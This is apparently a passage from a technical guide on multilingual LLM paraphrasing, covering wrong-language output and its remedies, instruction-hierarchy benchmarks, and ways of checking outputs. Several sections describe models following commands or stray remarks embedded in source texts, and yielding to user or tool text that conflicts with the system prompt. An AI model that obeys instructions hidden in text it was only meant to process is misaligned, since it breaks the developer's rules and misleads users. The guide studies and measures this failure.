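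Lower temperatures help when the software draws an unlikely token in the wrong language by chance. Lee, Woo and colleagues counted a sentence as Korean if at least 90 percent of its tokens were Korean. For the open model OLMo2-7B, the share of sentences that met this threshold was 30.4 percent at a temperature of 1.2, 86.8 percent at 1.0 and 93.8 percent at 0.7. Developers should therefore avoid high temperatures, but they can't expect low ones to prevent every switch.

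### Three languages in one task

The instruction, content and response in a task can each be in a different language. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* introduces MTM-Bench, which varies the three separately. The benchmark covers all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese, with 90 short tasks in each, so every model answers 2,430 prompts. The models have to recognise a writer's real opinion behind irony, find the final valid detail in a revised notice, or describe a change such as a new meeting room.

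The table gives the average joint success of 20 models, that is, the share of answers with the right meaning, language and form.

| Role of the language | English | Spanish | Chinese | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.018 |
| Content | 0.729 | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.029 |
| Response | 0.819 | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.113 |

The response language matters far more than the language of the content or instructions. The estimates are uncertain because there were only 90 basic tasks, but the 95 percent interval for the response language's range (0.083 to 0.156) lies entirely above those for content (0.012 to 0.049) and instructions (0.006 to 0.033). The effect was small in the task with revised notices, where many answers were just a time, number or name. It was about three times as large in the other two tasks, which, like paraphrasing, required the model to write a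 phrase or sentence.

The test put the instruction, content and question in one message with no system prompt, so the results don't show how models treat a system prompt in one language and a user message in another. The team had no native Spanish speaker and produced the Spanish versions with GPT-5.4 and Google Translate, so translation problems may explain some of the lower Spanish scores. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than the best models of late 2026.

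### How the three scores combine

On average, the models got the meaning right in 0.893 of the answers, the language in 0.905 and the form in 0.880. If these failures were independent, joint success would be

0.893 × 0.905 × 0.880 = 0.71

The measured average for joint success was 0.745. It would be 1 − (0.107 + 0.095 + 0.120), or 0.678, if no two failures fell on the same answer, and 0.880, the lowest of the three scores, if the failures overlapped as much as possible. The failures therefore partly coincide, but the measured figure is much closer to independence than to complete overlap.

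Repeating the calculation for each model shows that about half of the overlap comes from MiniMax-M2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7. MiniMax-M2.5 would score 0.50 if its failures were independent, but it scored 0.681. We would expect this gap if some of its answers were empty or unusable, because such answers fail on everything at once. For GPT-5.4, the two figures are almost the same, at 0.788 and 0.799. A developer who knows only the separate scores can therefore multiply them to get a rough estimate, which will usually be slightly too low.

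A model can score high on separate measures and still have a low joint score. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the meaning right in 92.5% of its answers, nearly as often as GPT-5.4, but its joint success rate was only 67.8% because it often broke the rules about form.

### An English prompt for a text in another language

In paraphrasing, the content and the response normally have the same language, and only the instruction may differ. MTM-Bench includes this case:

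| Languages | Right language | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 0.975 | 0.829 |
| Only the instruction differs | 0.939 | 0.795 |
| Only the content differs | 0.913 | 0.746 |
| Only the response differs | 0.860 | 0.694 |
| All three differ | 0.871 | 0.705 |

Giving instructions in a different language from the text raised the share of answers that failed the language check from 2.5 to 6.1 percent. Paraphrasing is thus one of the safer cases, but an English system prompt for a Spanish text may still make answers in the wrong language more likely. The figures also include Spanish and Chinese instructions for English texts, so they don't isolate the effect of English prompts. Translating the system prompt into the language of each text could remove the mismatch, but it may introduce translation errors.

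Models answer in the wrong language more often when a mixed-language prompt doesn't name the response language. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on prompts that combined an instruction in Korean with content in English, or the reverse. Human annotators expected an edited or revised text to stay in the language of the original, but a summary or explanation to be in the language of the instruction. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose the expected language in only 57.9 to 68.0 percent of cases. When the prompt named the language, all five almost always used it.

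General rules for choosing the language were much less reliable. Oh and colleagues put such rules in a system prompt and tested them on Korean instructions with English content. GPT-5.1's pass rate barely changed, while the open model OLMo 3.1's fell from 77.8 to 55.1 percent. Asking the models to decide on the language before answering didn't consistently help either. They mostly wrote in the language they had chosen, but often chose the wrong one.

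This suggests changing the system prompt in the running example, which tells the model to use "the language of the text" and leaves it to work out what that is. The developer's software can identify the language of each source text and insert a specific instruction, such as "Write the paraphrase in German." Naming the language doesn't completely solve the problem for small models. In the experiment by Ukarapol and colleagues, it reduced the share of summaries in the wrong language from 99.6 to 27.3 percent for Korean and from 98.5 to 0.4 percent for Hindi.

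English field names in an output template may also encourage a switch. In the object {"paraphrase": "…"}, an English word comes just before the model generates the first word of the paraphrase. This is an inference, since MTM-Bench didn't test such templates, but Oh and colleagues found that when English questions contained some Korean words, models were more likely to answer in the language of the last word. Having the model output only the paraphrase and adding the field name afterwards with software avoids the risk.

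### When foreign words belong in the paraphrase

Some foreign words are correct. A Korean text can mention Python or an iPhone, and a German report can quote an English slogan. A rule that forbids every foreign word would force the model to alter names or drop information.

MTM-Bench permits numbers, personal names and product names such as Zoom, but it rejects "Room 327" in a Chinese answer and "Professor Rivera" in a Spanish one, because Spanish has the word "profesor". To test the effect of this strictness, the researchers rescored 1,800 descriptions of changes and allowed a limited number of leftover foreign words. Joint success rose from 0.550 to 0.637 in Spanish, but only from 0.525 to 0.527 in Chinese. Strict scoring therefore explains part of the gap between English and Spanish, but hardly any of the gap between English and Chinese.

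A paraphrase can also obey a rule about letters and still contain foreign words. *CHERRY* (2026), which describes a system that blocks tokens by script, warns that a foreign expression can still get through if the model spells it in the permitted letters. Oh and colleagues found such spellings in Korean answers even without blocking. One model wrote the English word "mindfulness" in Korean letters, although Korean has an established word of its own. A character check would accept this, but a Korean reader might find it awkward.

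Some source texts mix languages throughout. Linguists call the language that supplies the grammar of a mixed sentence its "matrix language". The matrix language of "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트?", a question about warm-up sets, is English. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study generally expected an answer in the matrix language. But when English questions contained some Chinese words, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 8.8 percent of the time. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, tended to fall back on English, so the direction of the error depends on the model.

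Matching the matrix language may not be enough for a paraphrase. If a writer normally mixes Hindi and English, a version in pure Hindi keeps the facts but loses the voice. An editor may want that, but a researcher studying how people write won't. The prompt could include "Keep the mixture of languages" or "Write in Hindi, but keep names, quotations and common English loanwords," though neither wording comes from a published test.

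Wrong-language output can also make a model's answers look less accurate than they are. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026), adding irrelevant Hindi text to the prompt made Llama 3.1 8B switch to Hindi script in 58 percent of its answers. Of these answers, 148 were to questions the model had answered correctly without the Hindi text. In meaning, 120 of the 148 were still correct, but a program that looked for the exact English answer counted them as factual errors. Checks on paraphrases should record meaning and language separately, because a faithful paraphrase in the wrong language needs a different fix from an unfaithful one.

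### Comparing the remedies

Several methods go beyond the prompt. The table gives the percentage of output in the wrong language with and without each of them.

| Method | Model and task | What was counted | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | OLMo2-7B, Korean answers at temperature 1.2 | Sentences | 69.6 | 1.2 |
| Steering | Llama 3.1 8B, non-English questions requesting another language | Lines | 66.9 | 6.3 |
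| Switching off 100 neurons | Llama 3 8B, answers in 14 languages | Lines | 64.3 | 22.3 |
| Boosting tokens | Llama 3 8B, Korean summaries | Whole answers | 27.3 | 10.4 |
| Gating tokens | Qwen3-8B, translations | Answers with Chinese or Japanese characters | 4.5 | 0.1 |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the tasks and starting points differ. All the models are also small.

To penalise wrong-language answers in training, Lee, Woo and colleagues trained a model on pairs of answers, one in Korean and one in English, to prefer the Korean one. They found no significant loss on a multiple-choice test of Korean knowledge. But when Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 61.4 to 57.3 percent. Choo and colleagues suggest that penalising a whole answer also discourages its good parts. Their method changes only the probabilities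 of the most likely tokens at the point where the answer slips into the wrong language. In their tests in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, it prevented more language confusion than penalising whole answers did, and it preserved accuracy.

Steering changes the model's internal state as it writes. Sterz and colleagues averaged the internal states for the same texts in many languages. If v is the average for one language and c the average across all of them, then

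r = v − c

represents what is specific to that language. The software adds r for the required language at each layer and, if the prompt is in another language, subtracts r for that one. An earlier steering method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of questions from 64.4 to 52.8 percent, but with this one it was 61.3 percent.

The large improvement in the table comes from questions that asked for an answer in a different language. When the question and answer were in the same language, which is closer to paraphrasing, steering made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B already wrote 94.5 percent of its lines in the right language, and steering lowered this to 93.8 percent. A version with some extra training reached 95.8 percent.

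Switching off neurons is a more targeted change to the model. Nie and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with its multilingual version and chose the 100 neurons whose influence on wrong-language tokens had fallen most. Setting these neurons to zero raised the share of correct lines from 28 to 89 percent in Russian but only from 24 to 40 percent in Korean, and it hardly affected two other language tasks.

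Boosting makes tokens in the required script more likely, without forbidding others, by adding a constant α to their raw scores. This multiplies their probabilities by e^α before rescaling. With α = 2, the probability of the English word "reform" in the Russian example would fall from 50 to about 12 percent. Names in Latin letters can still appear if the model gives them a high enough probability. Ukarapol and colleagues also tested a version that boosts tokens only when the model's probabilities are split between the required language and others. This version produced 838 tokens per second, compared with 1,146 for the unmodified model.

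The gate used by Zhang and colleagues is a small extra network that predicts which scripts are acceptable at each step. It blocks the others, except when the model's leading candidates contradict the prediction. On sentences where Latin letters could be appropriate, it allowed 86.7 percent of the English insertions that human annotators had approved, so it would still block some product names and technical terms that belong in the text.

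Boosting and gating both tell languages apart by script, so neither can stop a German paraphrase from turning into English, which also uses Latin letters. The gate also can't distinguish between Arabic, Hebrew, Korean, Thai and many others, because it puts them in one group. Training and steering can distinguish German from English, but they require access to the model itself. Developers who use a closed model through a commercial service usually have to rely on naming the language in the prompt and checking the result.

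## How well does a system prompt hold under conflict, repetition and long use?

Naming the right language or template in a system prompt helps only if the model gives these rules priority over the rest of its input. Developers intend a fixed order:

system prompt > user's message > tool output

Tool output is text that software fetches for the model, such as a web page. If the system prompt requires JSON and the user asks for plain text, the model should return JSON.

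A source text usually reaches the model in the user's message or as tool output. The order of priority doesn't fully settle how to treat it, because a source text shouldn't instruct the model at all. The model has to reword it even when it is a question or a command, as in these invented examples:

| Source text | Paraphrase | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did the so-called reform fail?" | "What caused the supposed reform to fail?" | An explanation of the failure |
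| "Write to the mayor about the reform." | "Send the mayor a letter about the reform." | A letter to the mayor |
| "The reform had failed. (Shorten this.)" | Depends on what the prompt says about editors' notes | A shorter text |

In an ordinary chat, the first two would deserve exactly the response that counts as a failure here.

### Answering the text instead of rewording it

In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked six models, the newest from 2024, to rewrite, proofread, translate or restyle texts that invite an answer. A single prompt contained both the instruction and the text, labelled "Instruction:" and "Input:". The table gives the percentage of texts that three of the models rewrote successfully, as judged by GPT-4o.

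| Text to rewrite | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 93 | 95 | 81 |
| Request for computer code | 89 | 93 | 85 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning question | 56 | 70 | 22 |
| Story with a question about social bias | 11 | 32 | 15 |
| Plot summary with a question | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In most of the failures in the last row, the model answered the question. The texts averaged about 840 tokens, while most outputs had fewer than 200, so strict judging can't explain the result. The fourth row matters for audits because its stories come from BBQ, the test set that Chataigner and colleagues paraphrased. Part of that row's failure rate may come from the scoring, which also penalised rewrites that dropped the answer options.

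Longer texts made the problem worse. GPT-4o successfully translated 31 percent of plot summaries of about 360 tokens but only 2 percent of those of about 3,000. The position of the instruction also mattered. Llama 3.1 70B translated 82 percent of the requests for code when the instruction came first, as a system prompt does, and 8 percent when it came last.

Hwang and colleagues also told Llama not to solve any question or instruction in the input but to "handle it as text". This raised its success rate with mathematics problems from 92 to 96 percent, but its success rate with plot summaries was still only 13 percent.

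Stray remarks in a text can also mislead a model. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid three such remarks in each text, such as "(revise this paragraph)" or a leftover "Output as JSON". The 13 tasks included formal rewriting, polishing and translation. One of the three prompt layouts matches a paraphrasing service, with the task in the system prompt and the text in the user's message. An answer passed only if it did the task, ignored all three remarks and kept the right format.

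Larger Qwen3 models did worse than smaller ones. Without a reasoning phase, the average pass rate across the three layouts fell from 66.0 percent for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6 percent for the one with 235 billion. A group of commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better, but none was fully reliable. A reasoning phase helped the larger Qwen3 models that use only part of their network for each token, but made the small and medium-sized conventional ones worse.

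Su and colleagues suggest that larger models see a hidden structure in the text and take the remarks for instructions. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text probable:

ratio = perplexity of an answer that obeys the remarks ÷ perplexity of the correct answer

The ratio fell from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter model, so the difference between the two answers was smaller for the larger model. But all the faulty answers came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its style may be close to that of other large Qwen3 models whatever it writes, which would also lower the ratio.

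The texts in this test had clear boundary markers, so markers alone don't prevent the error. A paraphrasing prompt also has to specify whether the model should reword an editor's note, copy it or leave it out. The right choice depends on the purpose of the paraphrase.

### When the user contradicts the system prompt

XIH-Bench, the benchmark in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, measures how well 13 models keep to the order of priority in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. Three of its four tests concern rules that a paraphrasing prompt might contain:

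- In the format test, the two instructions demand incompatible forms of output.
- In the task test, the higher-priority instruction asks for a translation of a passage, and the other asks for an answer to a question about it.
- In the persona test, each instruction assigns the model a different character.

The fourth test is about security and uses access codes. Every model does each task with and without the conflicting instruction, and the result is a compliance ratio:

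compliance ratio = score with the conflict ÷ score without the conflict

Dividing a model's rate of correct formatting under conflict by its rate without conflict shows only how much the conflict lowers that rate. A model that uses the right format in 80 of 100 answers without a conflict and in 36 with one has a ratio of 45 percent. A weaker model that manages 40 and 38 has a ratio of 95 percent, although it uses the right format only slightly more often under conflict than the first model.

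In XIH-Bench, the average ratio was 45.2 percent when the system prompt conflicted with the user's message and 56.1 percent when it conflicted with tool output, so the system prompt held better against tool output than against the user. This might be a reason to pass source texts to the model as tool output, but the benchmark didn't test paraphrasing.

The next table shows six of the models. The columns give the language of the higher-priority instruction, and the figures combine all four tests and all kinds of conflict.

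| Model | English | German | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.9 | 90.9 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0 | 59.3 | 59.7 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.5 | 51.7 | 54.5 | 47.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36.5 | 40.6 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20.0 | 20.9 | 20.2 | 25.2 |

For these six models, the ratio averaged about 71 percent in the format test and 69 percent in the persona test, but only 46 percent in the task test. The task test is the closest to paraphrasing, because the model has to transform a passage without answering a question about it.

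Newer models resist open contradiction better, at least the commercial ones. Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, put rules about style, format and content in the system message and asked questions about images. In half of the tests, the user's message explicitly contradicted the rule. GPT-5-mini judged how often the models obeyed it:

| Model | No contradiction | User contradicts the rule |
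|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.4% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.9% | 8.4% |

When the system message was contradicted, Qwen3-VL-32B obeyed it less often than the versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters did (19.1 and 17.3 percent). Yeo and Kim suspect that training models to please users makes them less likely to follow the system message.

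As with bans on words, obeying the rules reduced accuracy. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the questions fell from 75.7 percent with an ordinary system message to 48.4 percent with one of the added rules, even when the user didn't contradict the rule. On a scale that gives an answer credit only if it also obeys the rule, GPT-5.4 scored 40.9 out of 100. Some of the rules required extra work on the image, such as listing the coordinates of objects, so the drop in accuracy is probably smaller for text.

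### Which language should the system prompt be in?

In XIH-Bench, models often followed the higher-priority instruction best when it was in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 11 points higher with English than with its next-best language. But Qwen3-30B did best with Chinese and Mistral Small 3.2 with German, probably because Qwen's developers concentrate on Chinese and Mistral's on European languages. GPT-5 did worst with English, though its scores across the six languages differed by only 2.3 points.

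A language that makes a system prompt more effective can also make a conflicting user message more effective. The average ratio was 52.4 percent when an English system prompt conflicted with a Hindi message, and 41.0 percent when a Hindi system prompt conflicted with an English message. A Hindi paraphrasing service may therefore be most at risk when a user submits English text that contains a command.

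Models resolved conflicts between instructions more easily when the instructions were in different languages. Scores were 3.0 points higher on average, and 12 of the 13 models improved. A change of language may help the model keep the instructions apart, but the experiments didn't test this explanation. The gain came mainly from conflicts between the user's message and tool output, where it was 6.2 points. For conflicts between the system prompt and the user's message, it was only about 1.6 points, as calculated from the published averages.

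Without a conflict, English system prompts led to slightly less accurate answers than system prompts in the language of the question, according to *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assembled 1,000 system prompts from random components, such as a role, an emotion or a request to reason step by step. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered questions on academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgement in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. Accuracy also varied more between languages with English prompts, but the researchers call the overall drop marginal.

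They then searched automatically for better English prompts over 25 rounds. A small model predicted how each candidate would perform, which was cheaper than testing every prompt in full. The search aimed to raise this score:

score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × (1 − variance of accuracy) + 0.125 × consistency + 0.125 × (1 − variance of length)

The software first rescaled each quantity to between 0 and 1. Both variances measure differences between languages, and consistency is the share of questions that got the same answer in every language. The search improved all four quantities by 5 to 10 percent. With the improved prompts, the models also reasoned more often in the language of the question, but the share of English in answers to Hindi questions hardly changed.

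Zhang and colleagues found that prompt components that set a role or a style tended to lower accuracy, because the models sometimes put the style before the task. The styles they tested, such as answering like Shakespeare, had nothing to do with the questions, whereas style is part of the task in paraphrasing. Still, a decorative role such as "You are a celebrated novelist" could pull a paraphrase away from its source.

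For a multilingual service, a single English system prompt is a reasonable starting point, since it is easy to maintain and often holds up well when instructions conflict. A model that is especially strong in another language may do better with a prompt in that language. The 1.6-point gain is too small to justify mixing languages on purpose, especially since answers in the wrong language became more common in MTM-Bench when only the instruction was in a different language. With a model like GPT-5, the choice of language hardly affects which instructions take priority, so the prompt can be in whichever language is most convenient.

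### Small changes in wording

Developers edit their prompts, and two versions of a rule that mean the same to a person can produce different results. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured this with variants of the IFEval prompts. For every original they produced nine relatives. Three rephrased it, three added a compatible rule, and three changed a detail, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". Their measure is

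reliable@k = test cases in which all k versions pass ÷ all test cases

Reliable@10 counts a case as passed only if the model passes the original prompt and all nine of its variants. GPT-5 passed 95.9 percent of the original prompts, but its reliable@10 was 78.4 percent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 61.6 and 27.9 percent.

The 17.5-point fall for GPT-5 doesn't come from rewording alone. The researchers also calculated reliable@4 for the original and the three relatives of each kind:

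| Change | GPT-5, reliable@4 | Loss from 95.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 90.4% | 5.5 points |
| Detail changed | 88.7% | 7.2 points |
| Rule added | 86.5% | 9.4 points |

For the last row, the program checked only the original rules, so the results show that adding a rule interfered with those rules more than new wording did. This matters for system prompts that grow over time.

If GPT-5 passed each version independently with a probability of 0.959, it would pass all four in 84.6 percent of cases and all ten in 65.8 percent. The actual figures are higher, so it tends to fail on the same cases. A developer can look for the source texts that fail repeatedly and test every new version of the prompt on them first.

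A small change to the number in a rule can affect whether a model follows it. In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for texts and varied the requested length from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many test cases fail, although the second limit is easier to meet. The rules were in the user's message rather than the system prompt.

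Whether a model follows an output template also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. Each answer had to be a JSON object with the category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases. They wrote four versions of the prompt with identical requirements and ran each three times. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained a readable JSON object.

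| Model | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 8B | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 |

Qwen and Llama mostly chose the same category whatever the wording, often in more than 90 percent of cases. They could still do the task but no longer formatted the output correctly. A paraphrasing prompt could fail in the same way, producing a good paraphrase inside a malformed object.

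No wording was best for every model. The second rewording more than doubled Olmo's rate but sharply reduced Llama's, so a developer who switches models has to test the prompt again. The 150-token limit on answers may have exaggerated the differences, because a wording that encourages the model to add an explanation could leave too few tokens to finish the object. Constrained decoding would remove most of these errors.

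### Do rules fade in a long conversation?

A user working through a document may send a chat program dozens of passages in one conversation, so the model has to follow rules that appeared many messages earlier. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) used simulated users who added, changed and withdrew rules during a conversation, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. Llama 3.1 8B followed 88.7 percent of the rules in force at the first turn and 65.3 percent of those in force at the eighth.

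Besides length, the number of rules could also be a cause. The conversations began with one or two rules and could have up to three at once, so later answers often had more to satisfy. The model also wrongly kept following 10.9 percent of withdrawn rules, not counting those that answers often satisfy by accident.

One attempted remedy, having the model write down the current rules before each answer, lowered average compliance from 79.3 to 58.7 percent. The model's list was completely right only 0.3 percent of the time. The model left out some rules, confused others and made up new ones from the content of the conversation.

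When software supplied a correct list of the rules in force at every turn, compliance rose from 79.9 to 87.7 percent on another set of conversations. But when the list also named the withdrawn rules under the heading "do not follow", the model followed 38.0 percent of them, compared with 13.0 percent without any list. Rana found the same kind of priming with some bans on words. Deleting an old rule from a prompt is therefore safer than leaving it in with a note that it no longer applies.

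Stronger models are much better at keeping to a single rule. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models on StateTrack-Bench, a set of conversations in which the user states one lasting rule at the start. Later messages stay on the topic without repeating the rule, and some invite answers that would break it. For example, the rule may require exactly three bullet points in every answer, and the user may later ask for a long comparison. An answer counts only if it obeys the rule and does what the latest message asks.

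| Model | Turn 3 | Turn 12 | Average of five depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 100% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 96% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 88% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 54% | 62.4% |

The seven models averaged 90.9 percent at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. Each model gave only 25 answers at each turn tested, so differences of a few points mean little. Gemini's low score at turn 3 suggests that the length of the conversation was not its main problem.

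When an answer failed, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation and asked the model to state the rule it had broken. It could do so in 70 of 79 cases (88.6 percent). Gemini gave 47 of the 79 failed answers, but the share was still 84.4 percent without them. The models mostly remembered the rule but didn't apply it, so a developer learns little about whether a model will follow its instructions by asking if it knows them.

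The other six models were also tested in conversations of up to 50 turns with rules on numbers, format and logic. They succeeded in 94.4 percent of cases at turn 12, 95.8 percent at turn 30 and 90.3 percent at turn 50. At turn 50 they could always state the numerical rules but followed them only 79.2 percent of the time. All of these failures involved counting within the answer, which is also a weakness with short prompts.

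Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found a steeper decline in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. They took rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real conversations and tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. With one rule from the start, average accuracy fell by 26 percent between the first and last turns. It fell by 38 percent with three rules from the start and by 63 percent when the rules arrived one after another. When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its initial level and then declined again, often faster.

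Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best, declining by at most 12 percent with a single rule. It still declined by 25 percent with three rules from the start and by 40 percent when the rules accumulated. Some of the decline in the other models may come from the set-up. When a conversation grew too long for a model, the researchers gave it only part of the history at a time, which could have cut off the message with the rule.

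In all three tests of long conversations, the user gave the rules. A chat program normally sends the system prompt again with every request, so the prompt can't drop out this way, but it does get further from the latest passage. These results may therefore overstate how quickly a system prompt loses its effect.

Many paraphrasing jobs can avoid long conversations, because the software can start a new one for each source text. But the model then no longer sees its earlier paraphrases. If a document mentions "the reform" in ten passages, the model may call it "the overhaul" in some and "the new policy" in others, unless the prompt specifies which term to use.

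## How can failures be detected and repaired?

Even a well-tested system prompt fails on some texts, so a paraphrasing service has to check its outputs. The quickest checks should come first, because an output that doesn't parse needs no further checking. The table shows the results of six checks on the sentence about the reckless mayor, under the system prompt that bans "so-called".

| Check | What it catches | A fault it can miss |
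|---|---|---|
| Parse the template | Broken JSON, a missing field | An empty paraphrase in a valid object |
| Identify the language | A German answer to the English text | One German word in an English sentence |
| Search for banned forms | "so-called" | "so called", if the list lacks this spelling |
| Compare meaning by embeddings | A sentence about another subject | "The mayor finally admitted that the reform had not failed" |
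| Ask an LLM judge | Most reversed claims | A missing "finally" |
| Have people read a sample | Changes in attitude and certainty | Any fault outside the sample |

Software can run the first four checks on every output at little cost. An LLM judge requires another model call for each paraphrase, and human judges cost the most. Karne paid native speakers 125 to 200 dollars to assess 200 sentence pairs, or about 0.63 to 1 dollar per pair.

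### What a similarity score misses

Comparing embeddings can miss changes in meaning because the similarity score depends heavily on shared wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a program that compared rewritten instructions with their originals and raised an alarm if the similarity fell below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite, which scored 0.96, turned an order to withhold a drug from patients with chest tightness into an order to administer it.

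A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the rewrites that changed the meaning scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. A good paraphraser can score lower than one that reverses the meaning, since a reversal often takes one word while a good paraphrase replaces many. In Frias's examples, reversed sentences shared about 72 percent of their distinct words with the original, and complete but faithful rewrites about 6 percent.

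Weakening "must" to "should" was even harder to detect than negation. In one of two test sets, every rewrite with this change scored higher than all five faithful rewrites. Changed quantities were almost as hard to detect. In a similar example, *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one with "may" and the other with "may very well". The similarity rose to 0.98 when one of them was negated.

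Frias also tried to repair the check by fitting a formula that combined similarity with word overlap. He then tested the formula unchanged on two other sets of texts. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and faulty rewrites) was 75 percent on one set but only 53 percent, close to guessing, on the other, which came from a separate writing session. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine embedding models gave the paraphrase a higher similarity score than the reversal in 79 to 90 percent of comparisons. The test sets had only ten pairs in each category, so these rates are rough.

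A simple word search can cover part of this gap. Software can list the numbers, negations and words such as "may", "must" and "some" in the source text and flag any that have no counterpart in the paraphrase. It should send flagged paraphrases to a judge or a person instead of rejecting them, because "failed" is a fair paraphrase of "did not succeed" even though it drops the word "not".

### Serbian paraphrases that passed the filter

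Karne's study shows how many errors can get past a similarity check. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased 300 English sentences and then translated the paraphrases into Serbian and Russian. The software requested a new version whenever the similarity was below 0.80, so native speakers saw only texts that had passed.

| Language | Passed the filter at the first attempt | Accepted unchanged by native speakers | Texts with an error of meaning |
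|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.7% | 96.0% | 11 of 300 |
| Russian | 98.7% | 90.7% | 10 of 300 |
| Serbian | 98.0% | 70.7% | 74 of 300 |

The filter rejected far more first attempts in English than in Serbian, but the native speakers found far more errors in Serbian. One likely reason is that the English step deliberately changed the wording, which lowers similarity even if the meaning stays the same. A high pass rate on such a filter is poor evidence of quality, especially when comparing languages.

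The Serbian figure reflects a strict standard, because two people read 100 of the sentences and an objection from either was enough for a correction. They disagreed about 23 of them. Most corrections were small, with a median of 2.5 words, but a small correction can matter, since the readers had instructions to object to a flipped negation, a changed number or a different modality ("may" for "will").

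Karne asked the readers two separate yes-or-no questions, about meaning and about whether the text sounded natural. Separating the questions is useful for repairs because the answers differed by language. Every Russian correction involved unnatural wording, while most of the English ones did not.

### Translating the text back

A developer who can't read Serbian can check Serbian output by having software translate it into English and comparing the result with an English original. Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) used this method in *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, after GPT-4o had translated 1,200 English prompts into six languages for a test of social bias. A program checked each translation for the required headings, a placeholder and exactly three numbered points, and requested a new version up to three times if something was missing. GPT-4o then translated a random sample back into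 English.

The median similarity to the original prompts averaged 0.955 across the six languages, ranging from 0.917 for Swahili to 0.995 for Nigerian Pidgin. Every median was above 0.90, which Saeed and colleagues regarded as the threshold for preserved meaning. But the middle half of the Swahili scores spanned 0.047, so if they were spread evenly around the median, more than a quarter of the sampled Swahili prompts fell below 0.90.

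The result for Nigerian Pidgin also shows a weakness of the method. Much of Pidgin's vocabulary comes from English, so a text can return to English almost unchanged. A model that leaves the text in English gets a perfect score. So does a paraphraser that copies its source, so the software should also set a maximum for word overlap.

Back-translation can hide errors or create new ones. A translation model may turn an ungrammatical Swahili sentence into fluent English, or lose a distinction that the Swahili text had preserved. If software compares the two English versions by embeddings, the comparison has the weaknesses that Frias found. The method is more useful when a person reads the back-translation next to the source text.

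### Can an LLM judge work in every language?

An LLM judge can look for specific changes, and a checklist greatly reduced wrong approvals in Kaliutau's English tests. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models as judges in seven languages. The models graded texts from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how closely these grades followed human ones. They then damaged titles and summaries in specific ways and recorded how far the grades fell. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the best judges in the study.

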